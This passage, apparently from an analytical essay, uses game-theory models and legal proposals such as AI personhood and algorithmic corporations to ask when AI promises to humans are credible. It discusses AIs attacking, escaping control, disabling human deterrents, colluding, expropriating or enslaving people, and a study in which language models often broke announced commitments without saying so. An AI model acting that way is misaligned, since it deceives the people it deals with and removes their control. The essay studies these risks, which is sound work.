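Salib and Goldstein leave discounting out of their calculation and say that including it would generally just mean more trades are needed. That is true only if the AI is patient enough. If δ is the discount factor from one trade to the next, an endless series of trades worth 3 each, starting now, is worth 3/(1−δ). This exceeds the 5,000 needed to make trading better than attacking only if δ is above 0.9994. At 0.9995, the series is worth 6,000, and trading becomes better than attacking after about 3,583 trades. At 0.999, the series is worth only 3,000, so no number of trades is enough.

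The more often the two sides trade, the less patient the AI has to be. If they trade once a quarter, it has to value a benefit a year from now at no less than 99.8 percent of the same benefit today, but if they trade every day, 80 percent is enough. The agent in the earlier examples, with a discount factor of 0.9 a quarter, would have to earn 500 a quarter from trade, or about 167 trades worth 3 each. The argument therefore works better for an AI that is deeply involved in the economy than for one that makes an occasional deal.

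The risk of being shut down or losing its rights also makes trade less valuable to an AI. Suppose an AI trades every day and cares as much about the distant future as about today, but thinks there is a 25 percent chance each year that humans will shut it down or repeal its rights. Trade is then worth about 3,800 to it, which is less than it would gain by attacking. People who want to rely on such an AI's promises therefore have a reason to make its rights hard to repeal.

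Another assumption makes trade look safer than it may be. In Salib and Goldstein's model, a side that attacks ends up with 5,000 in total no matter when it attacks, so it gives up everything it has earned from trade. But an AI that had already spent its earnings on its goals would have nothing to give up. It would compare 5,000 with the value of future trades, and if it expected only a few more, it would have no reason to hold back even after 1,667 successful trades. Salib and Goldstein do specify that neither side can know in advance when trade will end.

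The numbers are only illustrations. An AI with little chance of winning would expect much less than 5,000 from an attack, so less trade would be enough to keep it peaceful. An AI powerful enough to win easily might not need to trade at all.

### Each side has to expect the other to trade

Even if trade is worth more than a successful attack, neither side wants to trade while the other attacks. Suppose the AI gets 6,000 if both sides trade, 5,000 if it attacks while humans trade, 1,000 if both attack, and nothing if it trades while humans attack. If it thinks humans will trade with probability p, it expects 6,000p from trading and 5,000p + 1,000(1−p) from attacking, so trading is better only if p is above 50 percent. If peaceful trade were worth 5,100, p would have to be above about 91 percent, and if it were worth 10,000, above about 17 percent. Game theorists call this an assurance game,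 because each side will cooperate if it is sure enough that the other will.

Salib and Goldstein argue that law makes a difference because each side needs to know what the other will do, and the law can help them predict it. This is their reply to the objection that the two sides will trade whatever the law says if peace is profitable enough, and will ignore the law if it isn't. Judges, police and companies follow the written law by default. Unless that law changed, few companies would give an outdated model its own bank account, even if someone had shown them that it would be wise.

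One argument for granting AIs rights too early rather than too late is that, while AIs are weak, people can make them work for nothing, so sacrificing that advantage would be evidence that humans intended to trade. If humans waited until AIs were dangerous, they would seem to be making the offer out of fear.

Salib and Goldstein try to reassure people who fear that rights would be irreversible by predicting that humans would unite against AIs after a serious attack, and that legal rights probably would not stop them. But an AI could read the same prediction and conclude that it might lose its own rights because of another AI's crime. The law would then do less to raise p, and the AI would have less reason to count on decades of trade. Rules that punished only the AI responsible would help, but people would need to be able to tell one AI from another.

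### A corporation that AIs run and humans own

Arbel and colleagues designed their "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, partly to avoid that difficulty. An A-corp can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued, like an ordinary company. It has human owners, whose names it must disclose, but AI systems manage it. Because the law deals only with the A-corp, it doesn't need to decide how many AI systems are involved or whether they are the same ones as last month.

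The owner first gives an AI manager a secret digital key. The A-corp acts only when someone uses this key or a more limited credential issued by the manager. For instance, the manager might let one assistant read network settings and another spend up to $100. A public registry would hold the information outsiders need to check a credential and the limits on what its holder may do. A seller's computer could check both in a fraction of a second.

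This would prevent many disputes about authority. If an A-corp's agent tried to order 1,000 processors instead of 10, as in the earlier example, the seller would see the agent's limit and the order would fail. If the credential covered the order, the A-corp would have to pay. It could not argue that a rogue assistant had placed the order, because the law would not recognise the assistant as a separate party.

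The owners would normally risk only what they had put into the A-corp. Arbel and colleagues favour this limit because it would encourage people to use A-corps, and because making owners pay for harm they could not have prevented does little to deter it. Courts could still make owners pay personally if they gave the A-corp too little capital, mixed its money with theirs or used it for fraud. Owners would also be liable for wrongdoing they ordered.

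The proposal's most ambitious claim is that A-corps would respond to law even if no AI inside them cared about obeying it. Arbel and colleagues base this on their "resource constraint thesis", which holds that an AI needs resources whatever its goals, and can't run at all without computing power. If the A-corp holds those resources, every fine leaves its managers less able to pursue their goals, so they have reason to avoid fines.

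The managers would also have reason to choose their assistants carefully. In one of Arbel and colleagues' examples, an AI that wants to book a flight to Istanbul controls an A-corp, and another AI that wants to book a flight to Copenhagen asks for access. The first might let the second look up taxi fares, but it would be foolish to hand over the master key. An A-corp whose managers make that mistake will waste its money and eventually run out of computing power. Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving A-corps to be those that pursue consistent goals and look after their property.

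The thesis is most convincing for an AI with long-term goals and no other source of computing power. An AI that cares only about finishing its current task may not mind if its A-corp later goes bankrupt. One that can steal computing power, or buy it from someone who doesn't ask who is buying, can keep running without its A-corp. Arbel and colleagues expect most sellers to prefer registered customers, whom they could sue. But the paper accepts that some sellers would rather not know who is buying, and it proposes that the law require AI agents to register before doing significant business and require businesses to check that they have.

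Another doubt, which Arbel and colleagues acknowledge, is that a human owner whose AI managers had different goals might withdraw the A-corp's money and close it. Managers who expected this would have little reason to protect the money. The owner could give them a reason by letting them spend part of the profits on their own goals, as a kind of salary. As with the *peculium*, creditors can rely on the fund, but the manager's own stake in it depends on the owner's restraint.

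### Objections to AI persons

Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant argued in *Of, for, and by the People* (2017) that people could use AI persons to shield themselves from liability, and that the AI persons would themselves be hard to hold to account. In an earlier example, a solvent firm that answered for its agent faced an expected sanction of 72. Personhood would make the promise less credible if the agent had only 20 of its own and the firm no longer had to answer for it, because the same 90 percent chance of collecting would then be worth at most 18 to the customer.

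The obvious solution, making the AI liable without releasing the firm, conflicts to some extent with getting owners to register A-corps voluntarily. Owners adopt limited liability because it releases them from some liability, so the less it releases them from, the fewer will register. Minimum assets or compulsory insurance could reduce this conflict, but they would have the same drawbacks as they do for human businesses.

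Lynn LoPucki's *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) warns that software can already control some ordinary companies. Governments often don't know who controls the companies they register, and a company can move to another country to avoid rules. LoPucki expects companies without human controllers to have their greatest advantage over human-run companies in crime. A public register of owners would help only if most major economies required one. Arbel and colleagues propose that countries recognise each other's A-corps if they meet minimum standards, but concede that international agreement would be slow.

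Because AI agents are software, Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, would rely mainly on how engineers build them and on the systems they use. They reject managing AI agents through incentives and penalties, as if they were human. When an agent buys something online, it usually sends a request through an interface the seller designed, and the seller can set that interface to refuse certain requests. Desai and Riedl would also train agents to respect duties the law already places on human agents, such as loyalty to the person they act for.

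They mention a businessman whose AI customer service quoted the wrong prices. He honoured those prices and kept testing the software to prevent more errors. Nobody needed to sue or punish the software, because the man who profited from it took responsibility for what it said. This arrangement suits most of today's agents better than legal personhood would. It helps less with an agent that nobody owns or that can get around its developers' controls, which are the cases Salib and Goldstein have in mind.

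### What legislatures have decided

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider several ways of dealing with harm caused by robots. One was to make the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they caused. More than 150 experts opposed the idea in an open letter the following year. The Commission never proposed such a status, and in October 2020 the Parliament stated that AI systems did not need legal personality. The EU's AI Act of 2024 instead places duties on the companies and people that supply and use AI.

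Several US states have ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Utah's law also denies personhood to plants, bodies of water and the weather, which suggests that legislators were thinking of the Whanganui River as well as computers. An Ohio bill introduced in 2025 would have gone further by barring AI systems from owning property or managing companies. The Kentucky proposal of September 2026, described earlier, would also rule out personhood for AI.

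Wyoming and Tennessee recognise companies whose members govern them through software, often by voting on a blockchain. Arbel and colleagues consider the step from these companies to A-corps a modest one, although A-corps would not need a blockchain and would have to identify their owners. Delaware, where many large US companies are registered, still requires a corporation's directors to be human.

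A ban on AI personhood would block Salib and Goldstein's plan, under which an AI owns property in its own name. It would not necessarily stop a company with human owners from being run by an AI, unless the law also banned AI managers, as the Ohio bill proposed. Legislators who want to keep people responsible for AI could ban AI personhood and still allow such a company, or A-corp, provided that its owners couldn't use it to avoid paying.

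### Within and beyond the reach of a court

Legal personhood would add most to an AI's promises when courts can already reach the AI but customers have no reason to sue it. An agent that uses ordinary banks and hosting companies is within a court's reach, but a claim against it is worthless if it has no property. Personhood would let the agent be sued in its own name and own property, so a customer could collect if it broke a promise.

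If the same agent moves to its own hardware and keeps its money in a form that only it can spend, it is still a legal person, but nobody can collect what a court awards against it. Personhood may have helped the agent get there by letting it save money and buy the hardware. For this reason, Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to an AI's rights, such as a ban on improving its own abilities without human oversight. They would also base penalties on how much a violation helped the AI escape control, since the violation might not yet have harmed anyone.

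Legal rights would still be useful to an AI beyond the reach of a court, because the court could make humans keep their promises to it. Foreign governments can already sue a company in New York for failing to pay them, even though the company might struggle to collect what they owe it. An AI with the same right could deliver a vaccine formula before the buyer paid, and sue if the buyer then refused to pay.

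The company that lends computing power in return for software three months later can't use this solution, because the company has to perform first. Its only protection against an AI that can't be punished is the AI's interest in future business. Contract and property rights can make that business more valuable by letting the AI keep what it earns and enforce others' obligations to it. But if a court orders the AI to pay 80, it will comply only because it wants the next contract.

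## Promises made while weak and due when strong

An AI that keeps its promises only to win future contracts has less reason to keep them as it needs those contracts less. Suppose an AI that people can still shut down promises never to take more than a modest share of the world's resources. The AI gives up nothing by keeping this promise today, because it couldn't take more if it tried. The promise matters only once the AI is strong enough to break it, and by then people may be unable to punish the AI or hold a bond that it can't seize.

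Political scientists have studied the same problem as a cause of war. Wars destroy lives and property, so there should be some peaceful settlement that leaves both sides better off than fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) argues that one reason states sometimes fail to reach one is that a rising state can't credibly promise to stay moderate once it is stronger. Its rival may therefore prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, finds that large, rapid shifts in power underlie several seemingly different kinds of war.

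### Why humans might not wait

Suppose humans and an AI share a resource worth 1 in each period, and both have a discount factor of 0.9. A conflict would permanently destroy a fifth of the resource, and the winner would keep the rest. Humans currently have a 75 percent chance of winning, so they expect 0.75 × 0.8, or 0.6 a period, from a conflict. The AI expects 0.2. Both would do better with a peaceful split of 0.7 for humans and 0.3 for the AI.

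But from the next period on, the AI will be stronger, and humans will have only a 25 percent chance of winning. A conflict will then be worth 0.2 per period to them, so the AI will have to leave them only 0.2 per period to avoid one.

A conflict now is worth 0.6/0.1, or 6, to humans in total. If they wait, the most the AI can give them today is the whole resource, worth 1. If it leaves them z in every later period, waiting is worth

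1 + 0.9z/0.1 = 1 + 9z.

Waiting gives the humans 1 + 9z, where z is the share the AI later leaves them. This reaches the 6 they would get from conflict only if z is at least 5/9, or about 0.56. The AI can promise them that share, but once it is stronger it will do better by leaving 0.2, and nothing holds it to the promise. Humans who foresee this expect only 1 + 9 × 0.2, or 2.8, from waiting, so they choose conflict, although both sides know that a peaceful division would have been better.

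The result holds even if the AI isn't as greedy as possible. Powell works out the most that a rising party can credibly offer. Once the AI is strong, it can get 0.75 × 0.8, or 0.6 a period, by fighting, so it will never settle for less. Even if it left humans the remaining 0.4, waiting would be worth 4.6 to them, which is still less than 6.

Patience makes promises more credible when whoever makes them stands to lose future business, but here it makes conflict more likely, because the side losing power cares more about the bad years ahead. With a discount factor of 0.5, conflict and waiting would each be worth 1.2 to humans. At any higher discount factor, they would prefer conflict.

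Humans can reason this way without doubting the AI's motives or expecting an attack. Fearon argues that a declining state fights because it fears "the peace it will have to accept" later. In 1914, German leaders worried that a stronger Russia would press harder in the Balkans, where Russian and Austrian interests conflicted. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but the promise would not have been worth making, because Austria would have had to accept a more aggressive policy once Russia was stronger.

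A concession can shift the balance of power. Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few tiny islands in 1939, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to demand more, and the two countries went to war. An AI that asked for control of its own servers, and promised to ask for nothing else, would put people in a similar position, because it could use that control to demand more.

States usually can't stop a rival's economy from growing, whereas people build AI systems and can decide not to make them stronger. For today's systems, the equivalent of a preventive war would be to shut one down or not train its successor, which would use up far less than a fifth of the world's resources. But many companies and governments are deciding separately whether to make AI systems stronger, and each may expect the others to go ahead.

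### An AI too strong to punish

If humans do wait, they may eventually face an AI that no government can punish. In the earlier zinc example, Thompson finds that such an AI would steal from people if it dealt with them only once and they had zinc to take. Thompson uses the rest of the model to examine what else might restrain it, assuming it cares nothing for human welfare.

One possibility is that several equally strong AIs each control a different area. The local AI can take whatever people there produce, but people can move part of their production to a rival's area. If the local AI steals everything, it gets S today and only s in each later period, because people leave. It can instead "skim", taking a smaller amount T in every period and leaving people enough to make them stay. (This s is what the AI takes after people leave. It is not the sanction in the credibility condition.)

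Skimming is worth T/(1−δ) in total, and stealing is worth S + δs/(1−δ). The AI therefore skims if

T/(1−δ) ≥ S + δs/(1−δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1−δ gives T ≥ S − δS + δs, which is the same as

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

If S is 100, T is 30 and s is 10, this becomes 90δ ≥ 70, so δ has to be at least 0.78. An AI with a discount factor of 0.9 gets 300 by skimming and 190 by stealing. At 0.7 it gets 100 by skimming and 123 by stealing, so it steals.

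This is the earlier credibility condition without a sanction or a bond. The temptation, g, is 100 − 30 = 70, and the AI's loss in each later period, v, is 30 − 10 = 20.

Now suppose there is only one AI, or the AIs collude, so people have no alternative. Stealing everything still hurts the AI, because people who expect to lose whatever they make will make less. The AI can instead tax them, leaving enough to keep them working. The same inequality applies, but s is now what the AI can take from people who have lost their reason to produce. Thompson borrows this idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who used it to explain why a secure dictator doesn't take everything from his subjects.

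With or without rivals, this AI takes what it wants without paying, because skimming and taxing both bring it more than buying zinc would. It would break a promise to pay however patient it was. People could reasonably expect it to take 30 instead of 100, but nothing better. Even slavery would fit the model. Thompson points out that a patient AI that enslaved people would give them food, healthcare and education, but only to the extent that these raised their output.

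An AI that taxes people might gain by limiting itself further. If people produced 100 when they feared higher taxes and 140 when they felt sure of a 25 percent rate, the AI would collect 35 at that rate instead of 30. But it would first have to convince them that the rate would last, and its only reason to keep its word would be its interest in their future output.

An AI that expects to deal with people only once would steal any surplus they had, so Thompson has them produce only enough for themselves until the AI pays in advance for more. Suppose buying zinc from them would bring the AI a net gain of 20 on delivery, while ignoring them and doing something else would bring it 12 now. It will pay if a gain on delivery is worth at least 60 percent (12/20) as much to it as the same gain today. Once paid, people deliver because the AI could otherwise seize what little they have.

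This is the only one of the three cases in which the AI pays for anything, though Thompson presents it as the bleakest. The trade works because the AI pays first, so people don't have to rely on its promise. But in the model, the AI can only trade with people, steal from them or ignore them. An AI strong enough to take everything they own could presumably also threaten them until they produced more. It might also take back its payment, unless it had paid with something people could copy and keep, such as the formula for a medicine.

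### When people have little left to offer

This argument assumes that the AI wants what people make and can't easily make it itself. Thompson relies on comparative advantage, the principle behind the earlier example of the lawyer who pays an accountant. If the AI learned to run the zinc mines with robots, it might still get 25 a period after driving people away. It would then hold back only if its discount factor were at least 70/75, or about 0.93. If it could get 30 or more without people, it wouldn't hold back however patient it was.

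The AI may also want people's land, power stations and factories. If everything it could seize were worth 1,000 instead of 100, with the other figures unchanged, the discount factor would have to be at least 0.98.

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be very patient, because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. Some researchers want to train AIs to care only about the short term so that they have less reason to seek power or resist shutdown. If Thompson is right, that training could backfire by making a powerful AI more inclined to take everything at once. But an AI that could live forever may still expect a rival or a successor to replace it. A 20 percent chance of that in each period would cut a discount factor of 0.9 to 0.72, which is too low to prevent theft in the original example. So competition between AIs lets people leave one AI for another, but it may also make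 each AI less patient.

Stopping short of taking everything is a low standard. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, asks when people would be better off than if AI had never existed. In the model, people and an AI bargain over how to divide the world's resources. Suppose AI has made resources five times as productive in human hands, so people need only a fifth of them to live as well as before. If an AI doesn't care about people and has nothing to fear from them, it will leave them that much only if losing their help would cost it more than a fifth of its output. (This assumes that a fifth is also enough to keep them working.)

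Once the AI no longer needs any help, people can secure their fifth only if they can destroy more than a fifth of what it could produce. That becomes harder as the AI grows. Destroying 30 units would eliminate 30 percent of the output of an AI that could produce 100, but only 3 percent of the output of one that could produce 1,000. Mohseni concludes that trade can't substitute for an AI that cares about people. This conclusion depends on AIs eventually no longer needing people, which might not happen if people keep finding new kinds of work that AIs value.

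Mohseni also cites Matthew Barnett's opposing argument that an AI which no longer needs people has less reason to harm them. It might still harm them by accident, for example by polluting the air they breathe. Thompson suggests that people could pay it to stop, since they would be willing to offer more if the damage were worse. But they would probably have little to offer an AI that needed nothing from them.

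### Where cooperation ends

Salib and Goldstein divide AI systems into three levels of power. People can reliably control a low-power system, however much its goals conflict with theirs. A moderate-power system has some chance of escaping human control but would risk a great deal by attacking. A high-power system could reliably overpower humanity. They think legal rights can make a difference only to moderate-power systems, because people can control a low-power system without giving it rights, and a high-power system would have no reason to respect people's rights.

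They expect the moderate range to be very wide. If a war would destroy a fifth of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning everything left, each could expect 40 percent of the original total on average, so both would prefer any peaceful split that gave each side more than 40 percent. An AI would stop caring about such losses only if it could win with almost no loss or risk, and so quickly that people had no time to destroy what it wanted to seize. It would also have to gain nothing from human work. Comparative advantage could keep human work useful to an AI for longer, because the more valuable its own time becomes, the more it gains by leaving less valuable tasks to people.

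Salib and Goldstein recognise that a moderate-power AI might use its legal rights to grow rich, become a high-power AI and then attack people who could no longer win. They reply that without rights, conflict with the moderate-power AI would be practically certain, so at worst the rights postpone it.

Postponing it can leave humans worse off, however. In the example above, those who waited got 2.8 instead of 6. An AI that expected to become a high-power system might also trade only until it no longer needed to, much as a country may repay its debts until it no longer needs lenders. People could not count on its sense of honour either. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, doubts that AIs would have one, and adds that human honour has often failed when one side was far stronger, as some Native Americans found when they tried to make deals.

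Giving rights to a moderate-power AI is therefore much safer if something prevents it from becoming a high-power one. Salib and Goldstein's proposed ban on unsupervised self-improvement would help, but only if people can detect violations while they can still punish them.

### Slowing the shift

In the example, the humans' chance of winning fell from 75 to 25 percent all at once. Suppose it falls by 5 percentage points each period instead. A conflict is worth 6 to humans today and will be worth 5.6 next period, which is equivalent to 5.04 now. The AI can therefore persuade them to wait by leaving them the difference, 0.96, today. It then has to leave them 0.92 in the second period, 0.88 in the third, and so on down to 0.60 in the tenth. Humans never have to rely on a promise, because the AI compensates them for each loss of power as it happens.

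If their chance of winning fell by 10 points in one period, the AI would have to leave them 1.32 today, which is more than the whole resource. Powell describes a related model of Fearon's in which states bargain over territory that gives them military strength. One state gives up territory step by step without a war, as long as each small concession shifts the balance of power only slightly. War can follow if a concession, such as a mountain pass, suddenly makes the other side much stronger.

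A gradual shift makes conflict less likely, but it doesn't protect the humans' share. After the tenth period, their chance of winning stops falling and the AI has nothing more to compensate them for, so it leaves them 0.2 from then on. This is the same share they would have ended up with after a sudden shift, though they have several better periods before reaching it.

Even a gradual shift may be hard to arrange. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, expects AI power to grow in jumps, because new abilities can appear suddenly as developers add data and computing power, and AIs may start to improve themselves. He therefore proposes capping improvements in AI capabilities. A cap would have to cover every leading developer, and someone would have to measure what each new system can do. Goldstein considers AI capabilities notoriously difficult to measure, so people might discover a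 10-point jump only after it had happened.

The rising side can also limit its own strength. Fearon notes that European states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make matching gains, which gave the rivals less reason to attack. In the example, humans need to be sure of 0.56 a period, which requires that their chance of winning never fall below about 69 percent. An AI that wanted to avoid a conflict might therefore accept a limit on its hardware that it could not later remove.

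Humans could try to make themselves harder to exploit instead. Fearon points out that a declining state would keep its bargaining power if it could commit itself to fight rather than accept worse terms. Salib and Goldstein suggest developing an emergency system that could cripple the production of advanced computer chips. Losing that production would probably hurt AIs much more than people. Suppose humans could commit themselves to using the system whenever the AI left them less than 0.56 a period, and that using it would leave the AI with 0.2 a period. The AI would do better to keep its promise and take 0.44.

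The threat works only if the humans are willing to carry it out. If using the system would leave them with 0.1 a period, they would be better off accepting 0.2, and an AI that knew this could ignore the threat. Making the system automatic would remove the temptation to back down, but it could then go off by mistake, and a sufficiently capable AI might disable it before it goes off.

### AIs that check one another

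People might also rely on several AIs to protect them from any one that broke its promises. Suppose everything people own is worth 90, and they pay each of three equally strong AIs 5 a period to guard them against the other two. With a discount factor of 0.9, those payments are worth 50 to each AI, more than the 30 it would get if all three robbed people and split the proceeds. But if what people could pay each AI came to be worth only 2 a period to it, the payments would be worth 20 and the AIs would do better to collude.

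Goldstein describes how AIs might learn to act together. They could begin with strikes at companies that use AI workers, then pool money for research that benefits them all, and later set up police forces to protect themselves. They could use cyberattacks to punish any AI that refused to cooperate. If the guards are copies of one model, they may not need such institutions. Salib and Goldstein note that copies with identical goals that can coordinate are best treated as a single decision-maker.

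Competition between AIs could also favour selfish ones. In part of Mohseni's model, AI variants that keep more resources for themselves spread faster. For example, if variants that share their output with people grew by 10 percent a quarter and those that keep everything grew by 20 percent, a selfish variant that began as 1 percent of the population would make up half of it after 53 quarters, or about 13 years. Mohseni finds that AIs which care about people can persist only if something reliably penalises the selfish variants. Developers could retire them, for instance, or customers could stop using them. If people rely on other AIs to penalise them, those AIs need a lasting reason to do so.

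### Deals made before anyone knows who will win

Two parties may find it easier to agree while neither knows which of them will come out ahead. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes a case in which the United States and China each control 10 units of resources. AI will soon let one of them control 10,000 and leave the other with 1, and each has an even chance of winning. If going from 1 unit to 100 is worth as much to each country as going from 100 to 10,000, this gamble is worth the same to it as a guaranteed 100. An agreement to split the winnings would give each country 5,000.

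The two countries have less to gain from a deal as one becomes more likely to win. At even odds, each country needs only 100 units to be as well off as it would be with the gamble, which leaves 9,800 units to bargain over. If one country has a 90 percent chance of winning, about 6,000 are left, and at 99 percent only about 900. The stronger country rejects an even split once its chance of winning exceeds about 92 percent.

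A deal between people and an AI might look quite different. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible could value 10,000 units exactly twice as much as 5,000. An even chance of 10,000 would then be worth slightly more to it than a guaranteed 5,000, so it would reject an even split. A deal would still be possible, because people with the same attitude to risk as the two countries would accept anything over 100. If the AI got 8,000 and people got 2,000, both sides would prefer that to the gamble.

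Uncertainty also makes a preventive attack less attractive. In the earlier example, humans were sure that the AI would grow stronger. Suppose instead that they think there is only a one in four chance it will, and expect 0.7 a period if it doesn't. If the AI leaves them everything today, waiting is worth about 6.2, slightly more than the 6 they would get from a conflict. Patell and Guest similarly think that measures to show restraint can do more to prevent war while rivals are still unsure whether the United States will gain a decisive advantage.

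But an early agreement still has to survive the moment when one side learns that it has won. Forethought acknowledges that the winner would then have a strong reason to break it, and that damage to its reputation would matter little. It discusses several ways to hold the parties to their word:

- **Balanced growth.** The parties grow at the same rate and retaliate against small violations, so neither ever gains a decisive lead. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union worked partly like this, by limiting defences so that both sides stayed vulnerable. It could fail if one party developed a decisive technology in secret.
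- **Renegotiation in stages.** The parties agree on terms for perhaps twenty years and then negotiate again. The new terms would reflect whoever was stronger by then, and both sides might race to gain strength before the deadline.
- **Self-punishment.** Each party installs an AI-controlled system that would damage its own side if it broke the agreement. The other party would need to inspect the system to make sure that it would really work.
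- **A joint enforcer.** The parties build an independent force, run by AI, that is strong enough to make either of them comply. Whoever captured it would control everyone.

Forethought is more hopeful than not that some combination of these methods could work between two states. They are less promising between people and an AI that is becoming much more capable than humans. People would struggle to match the AI's growth or to inspect a system it had designed to punish itself. A joint enforcer would also have to keep getting stronger, and would probably have to be an AI. People would then depend on the enforcer's promise to protect them, even though it too would be growing too strong for them to punish.

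## Trained promise-keeping and how it can be checked

If people relied on a powerful AI to enforce everyone else's promises, they would need it to keep its own promise to them even though nobody could force it to. People sometimes keep promises that nobody will enforce, such as when they repay friends who would never sue or finish jobs properly for customers they will never see again.

In *Promises and Partnership* (2006), Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg tested whether people are more likely to share money if they can send a message first. In their game, played once between anonymous players, the first player can opt out, which leaves both with $5, or trust the second. A trusted second player either keeps $14 and leaves the first with nothing, or shares, taking $10 and giving the first a five in six chance of $12. Without communication, 44 percent of second players chose to share. When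 they could send a message first, 67 percent did. Under the theory of cheap talk, the messages should have had no effect, because the second player wants to be trusted whether or not they plan to share.

People who promise to share money might do so because they dislike breaking their word, or because they dislike disappointing someone who now expects it. Christoph Vanberg separated the two motives in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (2008). Pairs of players exchanged messages before learning which of them would decide how to split the money. The experimenter then gave half of the deciders a new partner and showed them what someone else had promised that partner. The partners didn't know about the switch, so they expected as much as those who hadn't been switched. Roughly three quarters of deciders shared when they had made the promise themselves, but only a little over half did when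 someone else had made it. Vanberg concludes that people care about keeping their own word, independently of what the other person expects.

This reluctance adds a term to the credibility condition. If m is what breaking a promise costs the promisor in its own eyes, the promise is credible when

g ≤ s + b + δv/(1−δ) + m.

In the laboratory, g was 4 and there was no sanction, bond or future business, so anyone who shared must have had some inner reason worth at least 4 to them. Much of this sharing was ordinary generosity, since over half shared with people they had promised nothing. Roughly a quarter of those who had promised broke their word to gain 4. A human promisee who relies on m alone therefore takes a real risk, even with small sums.

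### Why an AI might not care about its word

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains human honour as an evolutionary shortcut. The benefits of a good reputation come far in the future, and natural selection had difficulty producing people who kept promises only when their reputation was at stake. A general distaste for cheating was easier to evolve, and it also makes people keep some promises that don't benefit them.

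An AI system gets its dispositions from gradient descent, which adjusts a model's weights in small steps during training. The essay argues that gradient descent is unlikely to find the same shortcut, because a capable AI can work out case by case when keeping a promise is useful, without a sense of honour. For such an AI, m is zero, so only the other terms in the condition can make its promises credible.

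Training an AI directly on examples of kept deals may not solve this, because the AI could learn to value something that accompanied them. For instance, an AI trained on conversations in which people thanked it for keeping its word might come to value the thanks, and later find easier ways to get them. The essay compares this to people's love of ice cream, which comes from appetites that evolved for other reasons.

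The essay separately argues that even if an AI really had bound itself to keep a promise after becoming far more intelligent, people couldn't tell. An AI that was lying, or was wrong about its future self, would say the same words. The essay compares people in this position to someone buying a used car for $8,000 that is worth $10,000 if it works and nothing if it doesn't. The purchase makes sense only if the car is more than 80 percent likely to work, and a seller's assurances don't help a buyer who can't tell good cars from bad, so an honest AI loses a deal it would have kept. It could offer people tools for reading its mind, but they would have to take its word that the tools worked.

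The essay concedes that weaker AIs may keep deals, especially if developers have trained them to talk like honourable humans. It predicts that this training will fail as the AI becomes superintelligent, and compares the later AI to an adult who feels no duty to keep promises made at age four.

The argument about knowledge seems stronger than the one about honour. Evolution favoured promise-keeping only indirectly, through its effect on survival, whereas a developer can reward it directly and in every kind of situation. Gradient descent may also find a simple rule such as "keep your promises" more easily than a calculation of when breaking them is safe, for much the same reason that evolution did. So an AI might well acquire something that works like honour. It is much less clear whether that would survive a large increase in the AI's abilities, and nobody has yet been able to observe this.

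### Building the disposition on purpose

The case for trained promise-keeping doesn't require an AI to have feelings. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue in *Artificial Persons* that an AI with no conscious experience could in principle have what the philosopher John Rawls called a sense of justice, the ability to understand fair terms of cooperation, apply them and be moved by them. On Rawls's definition, someone with this sense acts from principles of justice "and not merely in accordance with" them. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only because customers count it is merely acting in accordance with honesty.

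They do not think today's AI systems have this capacity, or that later ones will develop it on their own. It would most likely come from deliberate choices in design and training. They also require the disposition to last, and doubt that a model that runs for a few minutes could qualify without added software that gives it memory and continuing commitments.

Today's agents often lack that continuity. *Empty Commitments* (2026) examines agents that promise things their set-up doesn't allow them to do. An agent might tell a customer that it will check on an order next week, although it keeps no memory between conversations and nothing will restart it. Better character wouldn't enable the agent to keep this promise. A promisee should find out whether an agent can record a promise and act on the record later before asking whether it is disposed to do so.

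An AI's disposition is in one respect much easier to test than a person's, because developers can make a thousand copies of the AI, place each in the same situation and change only the size of the temptation. A person offered the same bribe repeatedly would come to expect it. If the copies keep a promise when breaking it would gain 10 or 100 but start to break it at 1,000, that gives a rough measure of m. If 300 copies all keep their word in independent trials, the true rate of breach in such situations is probably below 1 percent, because a 1 percent rate would produce at least one breach about 95 percent of the time.

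### An AI that follows the law

Cullen O'Keefe has proposed building AIs that obey the law even when their principals would gain by breaking it. The proposal starts from promises between people. Suppose two AI companies agree to share their future profits so that neither has to cut corners on safety in a race. Each has to worry that the other's AI will later help evade the agreement. An AI told to make one company's shareholders rich could secretly earn money outside the company and send it straight to them, leaving no profits to share. It could also corrupt the courts that heard the complaint.

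Under O'Keefe's proposal, both companies would promise that all of their sufficiently advanced AI agents would follow the law, and a neutral inspector would check how the agents were trained. The companies would instruct the agents to treat the agreement as binding on them, since the law might not bind them otherwise. The companies would resolve any ambiguity in favour of tighter limits on the agents. Neither company could use AI to gain an advantage in a lawsuit against the other unless both had the same technology.

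Training an AI to follow the law would also make its own promises more credible, if the law or its instructions made them binding. A court could order a law-following AI to keep its promise and expect it to comply, without needing to seize anything. Law-following might also be easier to train than general honour, because courts and lawyers have already written at great length about what the law requires.

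But the law requires less than many promisees want. A party to a contract can usually break it and pay damages, so a law-following AI with money might choose to do that. An influential AI could also legally campaign to repeal an inconvenient law. Most importantly, the inspector has to be able to tell a law-following AI from one that only appears to follow the law, just as a used-car buyer has to tell a good car from a bad one that looks the same.

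### How language models treat their own announcements

Researchers have begun to measure whether current models do what they say they will. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in six simple games. In one, diners split a restaurant bill equally, so each is tempted to order an expensive meal that the others help pay for. The researchers told each model what it and the other players had announced and asked what it would actually do. On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6 percent of scenarios. Another AI model rated the reasoning behind 20,428 of these departures. Most of the models usually broke the promise without mentioning it.

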